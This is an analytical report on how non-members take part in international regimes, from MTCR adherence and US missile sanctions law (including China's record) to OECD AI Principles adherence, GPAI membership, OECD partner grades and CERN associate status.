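A state's status matters most under section 2797b of the U.S. Code, *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, which Congress enacted in 1990. The section requires the president to sanction any foreign company or individual that knowingly trades in items on the Annex and so contributes to missile programs in a country that is not an MTCR adherent. The item must be one that the United States would control if it came from the United States. "Missile" here means a Category I system or an unmanned delivery system of similar capability.

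The penalties depend on the item. For a Category II item, the company loses American government contracts and export licences relating to missile technology for two years. For a Category I item, the loss lasts at least two years and covers all American government contracts and all export licences for goods on the Munitions List, the American list of controlled military goods. If the sale substantially contributed to the missile programme of a non-adherent, the president must also ban imports of the company's products.

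The law exempts exports that an MTCR adherent has authorised under its own laws, unless the exporter obtained the authorisation by fraud. It also exempts exports to an end user in an adherent's territory. If a company outside the United States sells Category II gyroscopes to a factory that builds Category I missiles, four results are possible.

| Exporter's state | Buyer's state | Result for the exporter |
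|---|---|---|
| Adherent | Adherent | No sanctions |
| Adherent | Not an adherent | No sanctions if its government lawfully authorised the sale; otherwise sanctions |
| Not an adherent | Adherent | No sanctions |
| Not an adherent | Not an adherent | Sanctions, even if its government authorised the sale |

Adherence most clearly benefits an exporting country when the buyer's state is not an adherent. The United States accepts a government's licensing decision only if that government is an adherent. If the company sold the gyroscopes without a licence, its government could still protect it from sanctions by prosecuting it. Adherence also makes purchases easier for a buyer, because foreign suppliers can sell to it without risking their American business. The US president can waive sanctions in any of these cases on national security grounds, after giving Congress at least 45 working days' notice.

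This exemption could protect harmful exports. A government could declare adherence, license a sale of missile parts to a country such as Iran, and leave the United States unable to penalise the seller. In November 1999 Congress limited the exemption in several ways:

- A state that reaches an understanding with the United States after 1 January 2000 counts as an adherent only if it specifically agrees not to make such exports to non-adherents, or accepts that the United States may still impose sanctions for them.
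- A prosecution protects a company only if the president certifies to Congress that it was comprehensive and satisfactory to the United States. A finding of innocence needs a similar certification.
- The exemption no longer covers entities subordinate to governments that engage in certain transfers defined in another statute.
- When American action makes a country an adherent, the intelligence services must report to Congress any credible information that it took part in such trade in the previous two years. Since 1994 the president has also had to explain the decision and assess the country's record.

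The first of these changes removes most of the protection for new adherents' sales to non-adherents. New adherents have either promised not to make such sales or agreed that sanctions can follow, but they keep their advantage as buyers. Full members of the regime keep their protection as exporters, because the change applies only to states that qualify through an understanding. A state with a large missile industry therefore has a stronger reason to seek membership than recognition as an adherent.

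One government created this benefit without the agreement of the other partners. Its strength depends on how much a company trades with the United States. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, published shortly before the 2004 plenary, noted that dozens of sanctions had little effect on Chinese companies because most had no American partners to lose.

### China's promises and the M-11 dispute

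China has never joined the regime, although it has promised several times to follow its rules. In the 1980s it sold missiles with little regard for international controls, including 36 DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988. *Bridging the gap* (Huang, 2012), a study published by the British government, explains that Beijing originally considered the MTCR discriminatory. Western members restricted sales of ballistic missiles, in which developing countries had invested heavily, but kept selling combat aircraft, which can also deliver weapons.

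China made its MTCR promises in exchange for relief from American sanctions. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes the first exchange. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over transfers to Pakistan of technology for the M-11, a short-range missile that meets the Category I threshold. China tentatively promised to abide by the MTCR in November 1991 and February 1992, and the United States waived the sanctions in March 1992.

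In August 1993 the United States decided that China had again sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan, and it imposed sanctions that blocked some satellite exports. In a joint statement with the United States in October 1994, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg over 300 km. The United States waived these sanctions too.

American officials disagreed for years about whether China had also delivered complete M-11 missiles, a transfer that would have brought heavier penalties. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told the Senate in 1998 that 34 missiles had reached Pakistan in November 1992, nine months after China's second promise. The intelligence services publicly confirmed in 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles. The State Department replied that it needed a high standard of evidence, while critics in Congress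 accused the administration of delaying a decision to avoid sanctions. In November 2000 the administration determined that Chinese entities had transferred Category I items, and it immediately waived the penalties in return for a new promise.

It was also unclear what China had promised. A 1996 State Department fact sheet described a commitment to control exports in line with both the Guidelines and the Annex. According to a Senate committee report in 2000, the department had told Congress that China accepted the Guidelines but not the Annex. The difference is large because the Annex lists the items the Guidelines cover. Without it, China could promise restraint on complete missiles and still sell the parts. It was unclear, too, whether China accepted the partners' 1993 revision of the Guidelines, which extended the presumption of denial to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The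 regime later asked adherents to accept the whole Annex and all future changes, which addresses both problems, at least on paper.

### The 2002 control list and the failed application

In its November 2000 statement, China said it did not intend to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish export controls. On 1 September 2001, the United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for sending Category II items to Pakistan. American law treats all of the Chinese government's activities in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft as a single "person", so the sanctions reached beyond the company and stopped satellite exports to China for two years.

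China published its missile export regulations and control list in August 2002, two months before a summit between the Chinese and American presidents. The list was virtually identical to the MTCR Annex, according to *China's Export Controls* by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Huang found that the rules were stricter than the MTCR's in some fields.

Analysts disagreed about whether the regulations met the most important standard, a strong presumption against exporting Category I items. Kan pointed out that the regulations did not contain one. Huang wrote that they followed a presumption of denial, but described it as a requirement for specific approval and an export licence. That is a weaker rule than the MTCR's, since an official could approve every application and still comply with it.

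Enforcement was the larger weakness. The Arms Control Association found that officials took a narrow view of how buyers might use civilian technology for military purposes, especially when the buyer was in a country such as Iran. China published no figures on how many licences it granted or refused, and relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales. Customs officers at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers.

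China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, after the regime's previous Polish chair had invited it to take part. The partners could not agree to admit it at their October plenary in Seoul. "They're not there yet," an American official said in the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). In the preceding weeks the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically for missile proliferation. The partners did not take up the application at the 2005 plenary. Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge China's progress, but all the members thought China needed to block more exports.

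Zaborsky supported China's admission, arguing that membership would encourage the officials who were improving its export controls, while exclusion would encourage further sales. China also had practical reasons to join, since it wanted to launch American satellites again and take part in the International Space Station. Kan summarises opponents' warnings that China would gain access to intelligence, could obstruct decisions and would escape certain American sanctions. The concern about sanctions follows from section 2797b, because a member's export licences protect its companies.

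China's experience in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, gives some support to the opponents. Full membership did not stop China from interpreting its commitments narrowly. Shortly before the group admitted it in 2004, China contracted to build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. Pakistan did not accept international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, which the group's rules require. China later agreed to build more reactors at Chashma and argued that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the next two. The United States accepts that argument only for the first two reactors at Chashma.

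Huang reported that the failed application also made Chinese officials hesitant to apply to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms. They were frustrated that the MTCR had not reciprocated what they regarded as a gesture of goodwill, and they saw little to gain from joining since China already followed many of the rules from outside.

### Did adherence change exports?

Because the MTCR has no verification system, public evidence about Chinese exports comes largely from American intelligence and sanctions decisions. The dispute over the M-11 shows that such evidence can be slow to lead to an official finding, and that other interests, such as satellite sales, can affect the decision.

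The best evidence that China's promises mattered is the decline in its sales of complete missiles. In *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"* (2021), Lincy, the director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, testified that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after the commitments China began making in the mid-1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, likewise cites official reports that the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in transferring complete missile systems.

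Even this record has possible exceptions. Lincy mentions reports, which China has not confirmed, that Saudi Arabia received DF-21 missiles from China in 2007. NTI apparently does not accept those reports, since its profile states that no country has sold missiles with a range above 600 km since the DF-3 deal, apart from American sales to Britain. Satellite images from 2019 suggested that Saudi Arabia had built a plant for solid-fuel missile engines, possibly with Chinese help. Helping to build such a plant would be a more serious breach than selling a missile, because the Guidelines prohibit exports of production facilities altogether.

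Sales of components have continued, often through private companies. According to an April 2026 State Department report cited by the Congressional Research Service, entities in China are Iran's main source for a range of equipment used in its ballistic missile programme. State-owned firms have also remained involved. In 2011 one of them sold North Korea six heavy lumber transporters, which North Korea converted into missile launchers.

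In early 2022 the United States penalised Poly Technologies, the firm that had negotiated the DF-3 sale, and two state aerospace academies. *Export sanctions on three Chinese entities for missile tech proliferation*, a notice by the American law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the loss of all Munitions List licences among the penalties. Section 2797b reserves that penalty for Category I exports.

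China has also sold large armed drones to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, and some of these drones may meet the Category I threshold. China's 1994 promise covered only ground-to-ground missiles, and its 2000 promise covered only ballistic missiles. The sales may therefore contradict the Guidelines without clearly breaking either promise.

China's restraint was thus clearest on the exports it had most specifically promised to restrict, which is some evidence that the promises had an effect. But there are other explanations. Complete missiles are easier for foreign intelligence to detect than gyroscopes, so selling them carries a higher risk of sanctions. Pakistan also needed to buy fewer missiles once it could make its own, reportedly in a factory for which China had supplied blueprints and equipment. The effect of the promises is especially hard to separate from that of American pressure, because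 China made them while negotiating over sanctions and satellite launches. Its first promise had apparently failed within months. It is reasonable to conclude that the MTCR gave American negotiators a clear standard to demand, and that sanctions and trade concessions did much to get China to accept part of it.

Since then, the United States has not treated China's promises as protecting Chinese companies from sanctions. In September 2024 it sanctioned three Chinese companies and a Chinese individual under section 2797b, according to the State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions on Three PRC Entities* (2024). Either the department did not regard China as an adherent in the legal sense, or the Chinese government had not authorised the exports, and the published notice is consistent with both explanations.

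There is even less evidence about the adherents on the regime's own list. EU law already requires Estonia, Latvia and Cyprus to control exports of dual-use items on the Annex, so adhering to the MTCR probably changed little for them. Kazakhstan, which hosts the Baikonur spaceport, had more freedom to decide, but no public data show whether its exports changed after 2017. Sargison wrote that New Zealand believed adherence helped states improve their controls. This is plausible, since adherence gives officials training material and a reason to update their lists, but she gave no examples.

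### Israel

Israel applies the MTCR's rules but is not on the regime's list of adherents. It develops missiles and space launchers and is a leading exporter of military drones, so its decisions matter far more to missile proliferation than those of Latvia or Cyprus. According to NTI, an MTCR delegation visited Israel in July 2018 and discussed autonomous drones with officials and aerospace companies, and another visited in March 2020 and met the agency that controls defence exports.

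Israel thus receives briefings similar to those that formal adherents get. Formal notification would commit it publicly to later rule changes on which it has no vote. That may be one reason it has kept the looser status, though it has not said so publicly. China and Israel, the two most important exporters that follow the rules from outside, are missing from the regime's list, and the states on the list have much less missile technology to sell.

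### Reinterpretation by the United States

A partner can also change how it applies the Guidelines without changing their text. In 2017, the United States began asking the other partners to relax the rules on large drones, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains. Its March 2018 proposal would have moved some drones that flew below a certain speed from Category I to Category II. The United States revised the proposal repeatedly in response to comments, but the partners did not adopt it.

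In July 2020 the Trump administration made the change alone, announcing that it would treat a selected group of Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km an hour. This removed the strong presumption of denial for them. The Biden administration kept the policy and in 2025 loosened its interpretation of Category I further, according to Air Force Times' *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality*.

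In September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

The White House argued in 2020 that outdated standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime. Slow drones can also be more like aircraft, which the MTCR does not restrict, than like missiles. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, replied that reinterpreting the rules would let others ignore international restraints (quoted in Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). She also doubted that the change would win sales in markets that Chinese and Israeli producers already dominated.

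An adherent has promised to accept changes to the Guidelines and the Annex, but the American decisions changed neither document. An adherent that follows the text must still presume against selling a drone that the United States now exports more freely. The other partners saw the American proposals and could refuse to amend the rules, an opportunity that Estonia and Kazakhstan did not have. The partners' refusal preserved the text but did not stop the United States.

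Adherents can also reinterpret the rules, since every state applies them at its own discretion. This makes it harder for partners to criticise adherents. American officials objected for years to China's narrow reading of its promises, but the United States then adopted a looser reading of its own commitments so that it could compete with Chinese drones.

### Adherents to other export control groups

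Two older groups also accept adherents. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers goods that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear exports, as SIPRI explains. Both publish their guidelines and control lists and encourage outsiders to apply them. Kazakhstan is a formal adherent of the Australia Group. China was not a member, but its 2002 control list for biological technology was identical to the group's. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has given adherence more practical value than the MTCR has. In 2008 it allowed its members to sell nuclear fuel and reactors to India, which does not accept safeguards on all its facilities, partly in return for India's promise to follow the group's guidelines. This gave India access to a large market, whereas the MTCR does not entitle adherents, or even partners, to missile technology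 from the partners.

The MTCR's members used a different method when they wanted many more countries to accept some restraint on missiles. In 1999 they began consultations on a separate code of conduct, and in 2001 they opened the draft to negotiation by all states and ended the regime's formal connection with it. More than 70 countries attended the first session and more than 90 the second. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation was launched in November 2002. The MTCR counted 130 subscribing states, but China did not sign it. Countries outside the MTCR could help write the code, unlike the MTCR's Guidelines, and the members kept control of their own rules.

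## Non-members that adhere to the OECD AI Principles

A state that adheres to the OECD AI Principles promises much less than an MTCR adherent, because the principles are general and contain no control list. It also gains no protection from sanctions. However, it can apply to join an AI partnership in which OECD members and non-members have the same rights. MTCR adherents have no equivalent option.

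The OECD developed the principles in 2018 and 2019. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society met four times, and the organisation's digital policy committee turned their work into a draft. The OECD Council, where member countries make the organisation's decisions, adopted the draft on 22 May 2019. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD director in charge of the work, said, "Our ambition goes far beyond our membership" (National Observer, 2019).

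### What an adherent accepts

The principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Council addresses them to "Members and non-Members adhering to this Recommendation", so adherents include both OECD members, such as France, and non-members, such as Peru. The Council also invites all other states to adhere.

Five of the ten principles concern values: inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five concern government policy, such as funding research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. Most leave governments a lot of discretion. For example, the Recommendation calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm, but it does not specify which systems need them or who should test them.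 Two governments could disagree indefinitely about whether either of them had an adequate policy on shutting down AI systems, whereas it is fairly easy to check whether Kazakhstan requires an export licence for a rocket stage on the MTCR's list.

OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD describes them as political commitments and expects adherents to "do their best to implement them". Its decisions, by contrast, bind every member that does not abstain. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI website, argues that non-binding principles let governments adapt them to national conditions at a manageable pace. This flexibility makes it easy for a state to adhere but makes a breach hard to identify. The Recommendation has no penalties and no procedure for removing an adherent.

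### How a non-member adheres

The Recommendation sets no entry test and does not describe how to apply. The European Union's adherence is the best-documented case, thanks to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In April 2024 the European Commission told the EU's member governments that it intended to declare the Union's adherence at an OECD ministerial meeting in early May. National officials examined the text and had no reservations. After the OECD adopted the revised Recommendation, the Commission was to issue a declaration on the EU's behalf, subject to acceptance by the OECD's secretariat. The Council's note does not mention a vote by the OECD's members.

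The EU was an unusual applicant because it already took part in the OECD's work and 24 of its 27 member states had adhered individually. The OECD may examine other applicants more closely.

### Counting the adherents

The published totals differ mainly because they refer to different dates.

| Date | OECD members | Non-member states | EU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 36 | 6 | No | 42 |
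| December 2023 | 38 | 8 | No | 46 |
| May 2024 | 38 | 8 | Yes | 47 |
| June 2025 | 38 | 9 | Yes | 48 |

The six non-members that adhered at the launch were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to an OECD press release (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica later became OECD members. By December 2023, Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had also adhered. The total number of adherents was 47 in May 2024, "now including the EU", according to another OECD press release (2024).

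The figures for June 2025 are based on a newspaper report. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) described Saudi Arabia as one of ten "non-OECD member states" to have adhered. The number fits if the newspaper counted the EU as a state, and it brings the total number of adherents to 48. But in August 2026 the OECD's overview page still gave the total as 47. The OECD may not have updated the figure since May 2024, or it may now be counting 47 states and excluding the EU.

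### Control over the text

Non-members adhere to a text that only the OECD Council can change. Peru, for example, is an adherent but has no seat on the Council. The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added provisions on disinformation, deliberate misuse, environmental sustainability, and overriding and shutting down harmful systems. The OECD's overview page credits "Adherents" with the 2024 update, but the Recommendation attributes both revisions to the Council.

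Non-members had some opportunity to comment. The digital policy committee and its working party on AI governance prepared the revisions. The OECD can admit non-members to such work, sometimes with the same rights as members when developing a legal instrument. In December 2023 the OECD sent the working party's delegates a questionnaire, asking among other things whether the principles were still relevant. It used the results in a review that led to the 2024 revision. A non-member without a delegate in the working party would not have received the questionnaire.

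It is unclear whether comments from non-members changed anything, because the OECD's review (2024) summarises suggestions for the text without naming the governments that made them. There also seem to have been few replies. Seventeen respondents answered a question on the opportunities of generative AI and seven answered one on its risks, although there were 46 adherents at the time.

Egypt's communications ministry took part in drafting the OECD's recommendations on AI, according to Alaa El-Din in *Egypt partakes in drafting OECD Recommendations on AI*. Egypt adhered in March 2021, so any work the ministry did on the original text came before Egypt had formal status under the recommendations. A state's influence on the wording may therefore depend more on its access to the OECD's committees than on adherence.

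Existing adherence most likely carried over automatically when the Council revised the Recommendation in 2024, although some governments may have agreed informally beforehand. On the day the Council adopted the revision, the OECD counted 47 adherents, the previous 46 plus the EU, and the Recommendation has no separate category for states that accepted an earlier version. MTCR adherents explicitly promise to accept later changes, whereas OECD adherents seem to have accepted the revision by not objecting. They risk little by doing so, because they have no legal duty to apply a new provision they dislike.

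### What governments report about implementation

The 2024 review covered the principles' first five years and relied mainly on a survey that the OECD began in 2020. Twice a year, the OECD invites national contact points in 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies, and it publishes the answers in a database. In January 2024 the database contained 1,020 initiatives, of which the 46 adherents and the EU had reported 850. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three were developing one, whereas only a few countries had such strategies in 2017. The OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation.

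The figures show a lot of activity, but not whether adherence caused it. The contact points report on their own governments, and the database also includes policies that would have existed without the principles. Egypt, for instance, would count as an adherent with a national AI strategy, but it launched the strategy in 2019 and adhered in 2021, so adherence cannot have prompted it.

Assuming every adherent reported, adherents and the EU averaged about 18 initiatives each in the database, and the other 23 jurisdictions averaged about seven. This difference does not show that adherence leads to more initiatives, because the adherents include most of the world's rich countries, which have larger AI industries and more officials to write policies. Adherents also have closer contacts with the OECD, so their reports may be more complete.

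A better test would compare similar countries, such as Egypt and Morocco, before and after one of them adhered. The effect of adherence would still be hard to isolate, because most countries outside the OECD's list have endorsed broadly similar principles through UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021.

Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence than adherence is. Egypt's 2023 Charter for Responsible AI reflects several of the OECD's principles. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, all OECD members, drew on them in their national strategies. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI use the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. EU legislators had settled on that definition before the EU adhered in May 2024, so the OECD's text influenced the Act without the EU being an adherent.

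Most adherents that answered the questionnaire said the principles had helped them, and a few were neutral. The most common complaint was that the principles are too general for officials to turn easily into practical measures. Some adherents also lacked money or technical expertise. Several thought that managing the risks of AI would require regulation as well, and one wanted more work on whether the principles were effective for frontier AI. Some asked the OECD for more monitoring, including benchmarking, which suggests that not all adherents chose the principles to avoid scrutiny.

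### An outside assessment of Egypt

The OECD has examined one non-member adherent, Egypt, in much more detail. For the *OECD Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* (2024), it interviewed officials, companies and academics, partly during a visit in November 2022, and compared Egypt's policies with each of the ten principles. It found that Egypt had no dedicated national funding programme for AI and too little access to computing power. Egypt had passed a data protection law in 2020 but had not issued the regulations needed to carry it out.

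This review is more reliable than the survey because people outside the government identified specific gaps. It still depended on the cooperation of the Egyptian ministry responsible for AI, and it was part of a wider programme that Egypt had agreed with the OECD. Egypt could ignore its recommendations without penalty. Like the survey, the review could not establish what Egypt would have done without adhering to the Principles.

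In February 2026 the OECD published an index that tracks how well governments carry out the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). According to its foreword, the index has 28 indicators covering the five principles on government policy, and it compares OECD member countries. It is therefore little use for judging non-members such as Egypt or Peru. It also puts less weight on the principles about values, which are harder to measure than research spending or computing capacity.

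The Recommendation requires the digital policy committee to report to the Council again by May 2029. It does not require individual adherents to report, so the evidence will probably continue to depend on what governments volunteer.

### Joining the Global Partnership on AI

The clearest benefit of adherence is eligibility to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Fourteen countries and the EU founded it in 2020 to support research and practical projects on responsible AI. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI, bringing together all the members of both organisations.

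The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out the conditions for new members. A country must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate qualified experts. It must also pay EUR 20,000 a year, though members that already contribute to the OECD's core budget are exempt. Before the merger, GPAI members paid EUR 54,000.

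A country that wants to join GPAI first writes to the secretariat, which may invite it to submit an application form. The members decide by consensus, and the country may attend GPAI meetings while they consider its application. The Recommendation sets no such requirements for adherence alone, and adherence does not guarantee admission to GPAI. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had adhered by 2023 but are not on GPAI's list of members.

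Once admitted, a non-member of the OECD has the same rights in GPAI as OECD members such as the United States or Japan. The partnership's founding plan allows "no distinctions or disparities between members" (GPAI, 2024). All members sit in the plenary, which meets at least twice a year, approves reports and the work programme, and decides on new members by consensus. Countries that are not members of GPAI may attend as observers if the plenary agrees.

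Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the partnership to 46 countries and the EU. Saudi Arabia had adhered to the Principles only eight months earlier. In a summary of the meeting that welcomed them, GPAI (2026) described expansion "on the basis of shared values" as an important objective. Saudi Arabia punishes peaceful criticism of its government, so its admission suggests the members do not apply the human rights condition strictly.

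India, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI but do not appear to have adhered to the Recommendation. They were not among the eight non-members that the OECD named in December 2023, and the later totals are too low to include all three. They were already members before the merger, and the founding plan allowed for this, noting that every existing member had accepted either the Recommendation or identical principles copied into GPAI's own terms of reference.

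| Status | Countries outside the OECD |
|---|---|
| Adherent and GPAI member | Argentina, Brazil, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore |
| Adherent only | Egypt, Peru, Romania, Ukraine |
| GPAI member, apparently not an adherent | India, Senegal, Serbia |

The exception has made little practical difference to these three countries. India chaired GPAI in 2024, and the founding plan named Serbia as a co-chair for 2025. A new applicant could not follow the same route, because adherence is now a condition of joining. The two commitments can also diverge, because the copy of the Recommendation in GPAI's old terms of reference does not automatically change when the OECD Council revises the original.

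A non-member's equal rights in GPAI do not extend to the principles themselves. Singapore, whose digital minister co-chaired GPAI's ministerial council in New Delhi in February 2026, can block a GPAI report but not an amendment to the Recommendation, because it has no seat on the OECD Council. GPAI's budget is also part of the OECD's budget. Most of GPAI's decisions concern research and practical tools, such as data on computing capacity and a policy toolkit for governments. OECD members can more easily share control over this kind of work than over rules that restrict their companies.

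### The G20 AI Principles

China joined the other G20 countries in welcoming AI principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation, without adhering to the Recommendation itself. The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit in June 2019, a month after the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation. Thirteen of the 19 countries then in the G20 had already signed up through the OECD. The other six were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

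The G20 brought in six states within weeks, including several with large populations or major AI industries. Five states adhered over the following six years: Egypt, Malta, Singapore, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia. Of the six that the G20 brought in, only Saudi Arabia is known to have adhered since.

China could endorse the G20 principles more easily than it could adhere to the OECD Recommendation, because it is a full member of the G20 and took part in the decision as an equal. Adhering would have meant accepting a continuing status under an organisation it does not belong to. The endorsement also created a weaker link to the OECD. The OECD Council's later revisions did not change the G20's text, and endorsing that text alone does not meet GPAI's condition for new members. To join GPAI, China would have to adhere to the Recommendation and then win the agreement of every GPAI member, including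 the United States and India.

Adherents can join AI bodies that China leads. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil and Serbia among the founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promoted. Brazil has been an adherent since 2019, and Serbia is a GPAI member. Signing did not break either country's commitments to the OECD, since the Recommendation encourages governments to work together in "other global and regional fora".

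## Associate members and their limited share in decisions

Some associates take part in decisions, which observers and adherents never do. In GPAI, a special arrangement gives non-members of the OECD the same rights as members. The OECD's other committees admit non-members under general rules, which the Council adopted in a resolution on 6 July 2022 (OECD, 2022). An OECD plan for the Trade Committee, updated in November 2025, still relies on these rules.

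The resolution calls any non-member that takes part in a committee's work a "Partner". It covers the committees on subjects such as trade, health and investment, and their working groups, but not the Council or its standing committees.

### The OECD's three grades

A Partner can be an Invitee, a Participant or an Associate.

| | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meetings** | One at a time, sometimes for certain agenda items only | All, except confidential discussions | All, with a few excluded subjects |
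| **Speaking** | At the chair's discretion | Yes, and may propose agenda items | Yes, as a member does |
| **Holding office** | No | No | Yes |
| **Part in decisions** | No | No | Yes |
| **Effect of decisions** | Not binding | Binding only if it expressly agrees | Binding unless it states otherwise |
| **Conditions** | Contribute to the discussion | Contribute actively and supply information | Also adhere to specified instruments and show commitment through its policies |
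| **Usual fee for a committee, 2024** | None | EUR 13,800 | EUR 26,000 or EUR 65,800 |

The OECD's summary of the scheme gives the fees and lists several exceptions. Each committee chooses one of the two Associate rates and must charge it to all its Associates.

If a committee agrees on a new way of reporting investment data, an Associate that does not react has accepted it, while a Participant that does not react has no duty to use it. An Associate can help write a conclusion and then decline to follow it, much like an observer that argues for weak rules and stays outside them. But the Associate has to decline openly, and it has already adhered to the committee's main instruments.

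An Associate's share in decisions can be narrow, as it is in the OECD's Investment Committee. According to the OECD's *Participation Plan* for that committee, last updated in September 2024, a state must adhere to four instruments to become an Associate in the whole committee. Two are codes on removing restrictions on capital movements and on cross-border services. The others are a declaration on international investment and multinational enterprises, and a recommendation on how to define foreign direct investment in statistics. No state had met all four conditions and become an Associate in the whole committee.

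Fourteen states, including Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uruguay, had adhered only to the declaration. They are Associates when the committee works on the declaration and in its working party on responsible business conduct, and they pay a reduced fee of EUR 9,000. Egypt, an Associate since 2007, can take part in decisions about how multinational companies should behave, but not in decisions about the codes on capital and services. Members give Associates a nearly full share in a small number of decisions, and each state's commitments determine which ones.

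Associate status can also apply to a single project. The OECD's committee on public governance has no Associates, but the OECD lists eight Associates for its survey of public trust in government. They pay nothing and must agree to supply data and publish the results. The OECD has used associate status on a much larger scale in its tax negotiations.

Some large states have shown little interest in becoming Associates. In July 2009 the OECD invited China, India and South Africa to be Associates in a discussion forum on freedom of investment. They had still not accepted in September 2024, although the forum charges no fee. Indonesia and Russia accepted the same invitation within five months. China, India and South Africa may not have accepted because they can attend as Invitees, which gives them most of the information without any presumption that they accept the conclusions, but the plan gives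 no reasons.

### How the members protect themselves

A state can apply on its own initiative to join a committee's work. The secretariat notifies the External Relations Committee, on which all members sit. If any member objects within 15 days, the application fails, and the resolution does not require the member to give a reason. A committee can also propose a Partner itself, but the Council must approve the committee's plan for involving non-members by mutual agreement, so a member can object at that stage too.

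The resolution is less strict for Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which the Council has designated as Key Partners. Any committee may invite them as Invitees or Participants without asking the Council first, but it still needs approval to make them Associates.

A committee's chair can mark a discussion as confidential, which excludes Invitees and Participants. The resolution has no equivalent rule for Associates, but it excludes them from discussions on admitting new members to the OECD and on whether another state may adhere to an instrument that they have not adhered to themselves. For example, Egypt could comment on a new applicant to the investment declaration, but not on an applicant to the code on capital movements. An Associate's invitation can also exclude it from other activities.

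Either side can end an Associate's or Participant's status with twelve months' notice. If a Partner fails to meet its obligations, including payment of the fee, repeatedly or for a year or more, the committee can suspend it, and the Council can then end its participation. But on 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council immediately suspended Russia, which was then an Associate in the investment forum and a Participant in other bodies.

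These safeguards mostly limit who can become an Associate and which subjects Associates discuss. They do little about an Associate that disagrees with everyone else in an ordinary committee meeting. The OECD describes Associates as having the same rights and obligations as members in the work they join, and nothing in the resolution prevents them from objecting to a conclusion. An Associate could presumably delay a committee that works by consensus, but it could not prevent the Council from adopting an instrument, because only members sit on the Council.

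A state that is about to join the OECD can have fewer rights in a committee than an Associate that never intends to join. Brazil, which is negotiating membership, attends the non-confidential meetings of nearly all committees as a candidate but takes no part in their decisions. It does take part in decisions in the work on the investment declaration, where it is also an Associate.

### CERN: contributions without a vote

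CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives its associates a seat on its governing council but no vote. The council created the status in June 2010, when it opened membership and associate membership to states anywhere in the world, according to CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010). CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associates, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and Ukraine.

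There are two kinds of associate. A regular associate can keep its status indefinitely. The other kind is preparing for full membership and must spend at least two years in that stage.

| | Regular associate | Associate preparing for membership | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Council sessions** | Open and Restricted | Open and Restricted | Open, Restricted and Closed |
| **Vote** | No | No | Yes |
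| **Yearly contribution** | At least 10% of a member's share | At least 25% at first, then rising | Full share, based on national income |
| **Duration** | Indefinite | Normally two to five years | Indefinite |

The figures for minimum contributions come from *CERN's Enlargement Policy*, a presentation by Tsesmelis (2017), the official then in charge of relations with these states. The attendance rules are in the council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), which also allow only a member state or the council's president to propose an amendment and require consensus among the members to admit an associate.

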